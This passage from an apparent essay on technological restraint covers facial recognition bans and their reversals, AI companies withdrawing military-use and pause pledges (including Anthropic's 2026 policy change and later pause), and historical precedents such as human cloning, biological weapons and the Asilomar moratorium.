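Owners made most of the decisions to abandon a system. Court cases took years, and in Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to get a settlement. Organisations found it easier to drop a chatbot than software that other work depended on. When a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to create a new process quickly. People who want to refuse a system therefore have a practical reason to act early, before an agency loses the staff who could do the work without the software.

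One customer's decision may have little effect on the vendor. Palo Alto and Los Angeles both stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, but dozens of other cities had contracts. A month after Los Angeles stopped, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking has kept versions of the software in use. The relevant laws that Johnson and colleagues found all banned using a technology rather than developing it.

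### Facial recognition bans since 2019

Facial recognition has the longest record of bans of any kind of AI. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using it (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). By the end of 2020 about 18 cities had banned it in policing, and five more municipalities followed in 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that none followed in 2022 or 2023.

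| Place | Original restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City departments, 2019 | Voters loosened the rules for police in 2024 |
| Boston | City government, 2020 | Kept |
| Portland, Oregon | City government and many private businesses, 2020 | Kept |
| Vermont | Nearly all police use, 2020 | Allowed for child sex crimes from 2021 |
| California | Police body cameras, 2020 | Expired at the end of 2022 |
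| New Orleans | Police, December 2020 | Reversed in July 2022 |
| Virginia | Local police, 2021 | Ended in July 2022 |

Portland has the strictest ban on facial recognition. A company that breaks it may have to pay $1,000 a day, although people can still unlock their phones with their faces, as Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US* explains. In April 2026, Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) still cited Boston and Portland as examples of restriction. California's moratorium expired after legislators failed to make it permanent, according to CPO Magazine.

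Some U.S. cities have reversed bans on facial recognition. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversals to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. In New Orleans, homicide reports over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two years, according to a Reuters story republished by Towleroad. The city council let police use the technology in investigations again, with new "guardrails", according to Security Sales & Integration's *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate*.

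The first results were poor. In 2023 Politico examined records of the New Orleans searches from October 2022 to August 2023. Police had carried out 15, all but one for Black suspects. Six produced a match, and three of the matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few to judge the technology, but they give little reason to think the earlier ban had been causing the rise in murders. Officers also got around the guardrails by receiving live alerts from Project NOLA.

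Police in other cities also found ways around their bans. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them since 2019, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had asked a neighbouring force for at least 13. These searches show a gap in the bans, but their small number suggests that the bans worked. New York's police, who had no ban, used facial recognition in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. New York has roughly ten times San Francisco's population, so a similar rate would have meant more than 2,000 cases in San Francisco over the same length of time. Even if reporters found only a small fraction of the forbidden searches, the ban probably prevented most of the searches that San Francisco's police would otherwise have run.

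The bans' effect on crime is less clear. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. The study measured adoption rather than bans, and the cities that adopted the technology may have differed in other ways. But if the technology does reduce violence, a lasting ban gives up that benefit, and people who favor refusal need to weigh the loss.

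San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition has since weakened. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance technology before the city approves a policy for it. Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* expected the measure to significantly deregulate police use of facial recognition. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the ban is now ineffective.

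Decisions to allow surveillance do not always last either. In November 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock's licence-plate readers. Five months earlier, a majority had voted to keep them, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the change to worries about privacy and abuse by police. Five Democrats in Congress have reintroduced a bill to ban federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that the bill would also make some federal grants to states depend on their passing matching bans. Police barred from using facial recognition would then have fewer neighbouring forces to ask for help, but Congress has not passed the bill.

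### Promises by AI companies

A company can break a promise more easily than a city can repeal an ordinance, because the company does not need a public vote. In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google said it would not pursue four kinds of AI: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law or human rights.

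Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, justified the change in a blog post by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The new principles replaced bright-line rules with risk management, promising human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. That December, the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

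Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also dropped bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Narrower limits have sometimes lasted longer. For example, Anthropic kept two limits on military use in February 2026, even though it lost government business as a result.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

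In the same month, Anthropic withdrew a different commitment. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, omitted it.

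Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended.
- Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

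A refuser can answer that the promise was meant for exactly the situation the third reason describes, and that the company should stop if nobody can make the safeguards work. Anthropic replies with a version of the futility argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

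The argument depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Anthropic has some evidence of such influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But competitors that copy Anthropic's promises may also copy its decision to withdraw one.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could take over AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless rival, when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider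 pausing.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026 before Anthropic's stock market listing, says that the company "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories, who disagree about much else, include Nate Soares, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whose movement wants faster progress. Anthropic did weaken its pledges in February, when it gave up an obligation to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced and explained the change.

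Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause anyway. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the delay, like OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year, shows that a company can stop for a while without a binding promise.

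Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, opposes stopping for good because not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He considers even a general pause infeasible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible. Both men doubt that one country can safely stop alone for long, but they disagree about whether stopping could persuade the other country to join.

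### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), lists technologies that people have held back from, including human cloning, some genetic engineering and nuclear power. She offers them as counterexamples to the belief that people always build what is useful and possible, on which the futility argument often rests. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has a longer history than sceptics assume. Such cases are easy to overlook because unbuilt technologies leave less of a record than widely used ones.

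Restraint can last even when it is unwise. One of Grace's examples is the American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

Human reproductive cloning is one of the clearest cases of lasting restraint. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Demand is low because most people who want children have better options, and the procedure would endanger both mother and child. Few laboratories have the skills, and a scientist who cloned a person could expect disgrace. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies in China in 2018, went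 to prison. His case shows that one determined person can break such a norm, but others did not quickly follow him.

Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned the weapons entirely. Most governments had little use for them, since disease spreads unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own soldiers. But the treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. The ban probably kept many countries from building biological weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful.

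Biologists have also used a temporary moratorium. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules under which the work resumed. This could count as a success for someone who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, but not for someone who objected to genetic engineering itself.

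#### Which conditions hold for AI

Four conditions helped in these cases: low demand, visible violations, few capable makers and a shared norm. Cloning had most of them. Biological weapons had a norm and fairly low demand, but violations were hard to see. AI systems differ from one another just as much:

| System | Low demand? | Visible violations? | Few makers? | Shared norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
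| Software that predicts crime from faces | Yes, if buyers know it cannot work | Rarely | No | Strong among researchers |
| Live facial recognition by police | No | Partly | No | Partial in the United States |
| AI for weapons | No | Rarely | No | Weak |
| Training the most capable models | No | Mostly | Yes, for now | Only beginning |

Software that predicts crime from faces is the easiest of these to give up. Anyone with enough photographs could build another version, but it would be no more useful than earlier ones.

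Police want live facial recognition, many vendors sell it, and people cannot see the software behind a camera. The ACLU reports that police and other officials across the United States recognize that the public does not accept live use on the streets. That norm may explain why live networks remain rare in American cities without a ban. It does not extend to Britain, where police in London and elsewhere regularly scan crowds.

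AI for weapons meets almost none of the conditions. Armies want it, and much of it is software that an inspector could not tell apart from a civilian program. The Pentagon continued Project Maven after Google left, so the futility argument is strong against any claim that one company's refusal will prevent a weapon.

Demand for the most capable models is enormous, but few companies can train them, and inspectors could find the data centres. A norm may be starting to form. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. But a slowdown would stop short of a ban, and these companies are still competing.

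Cheaper training will also let more people build AI, so an agreement to stop would be easier to enforce while a frontier training run still needs a building full of specialised chips.
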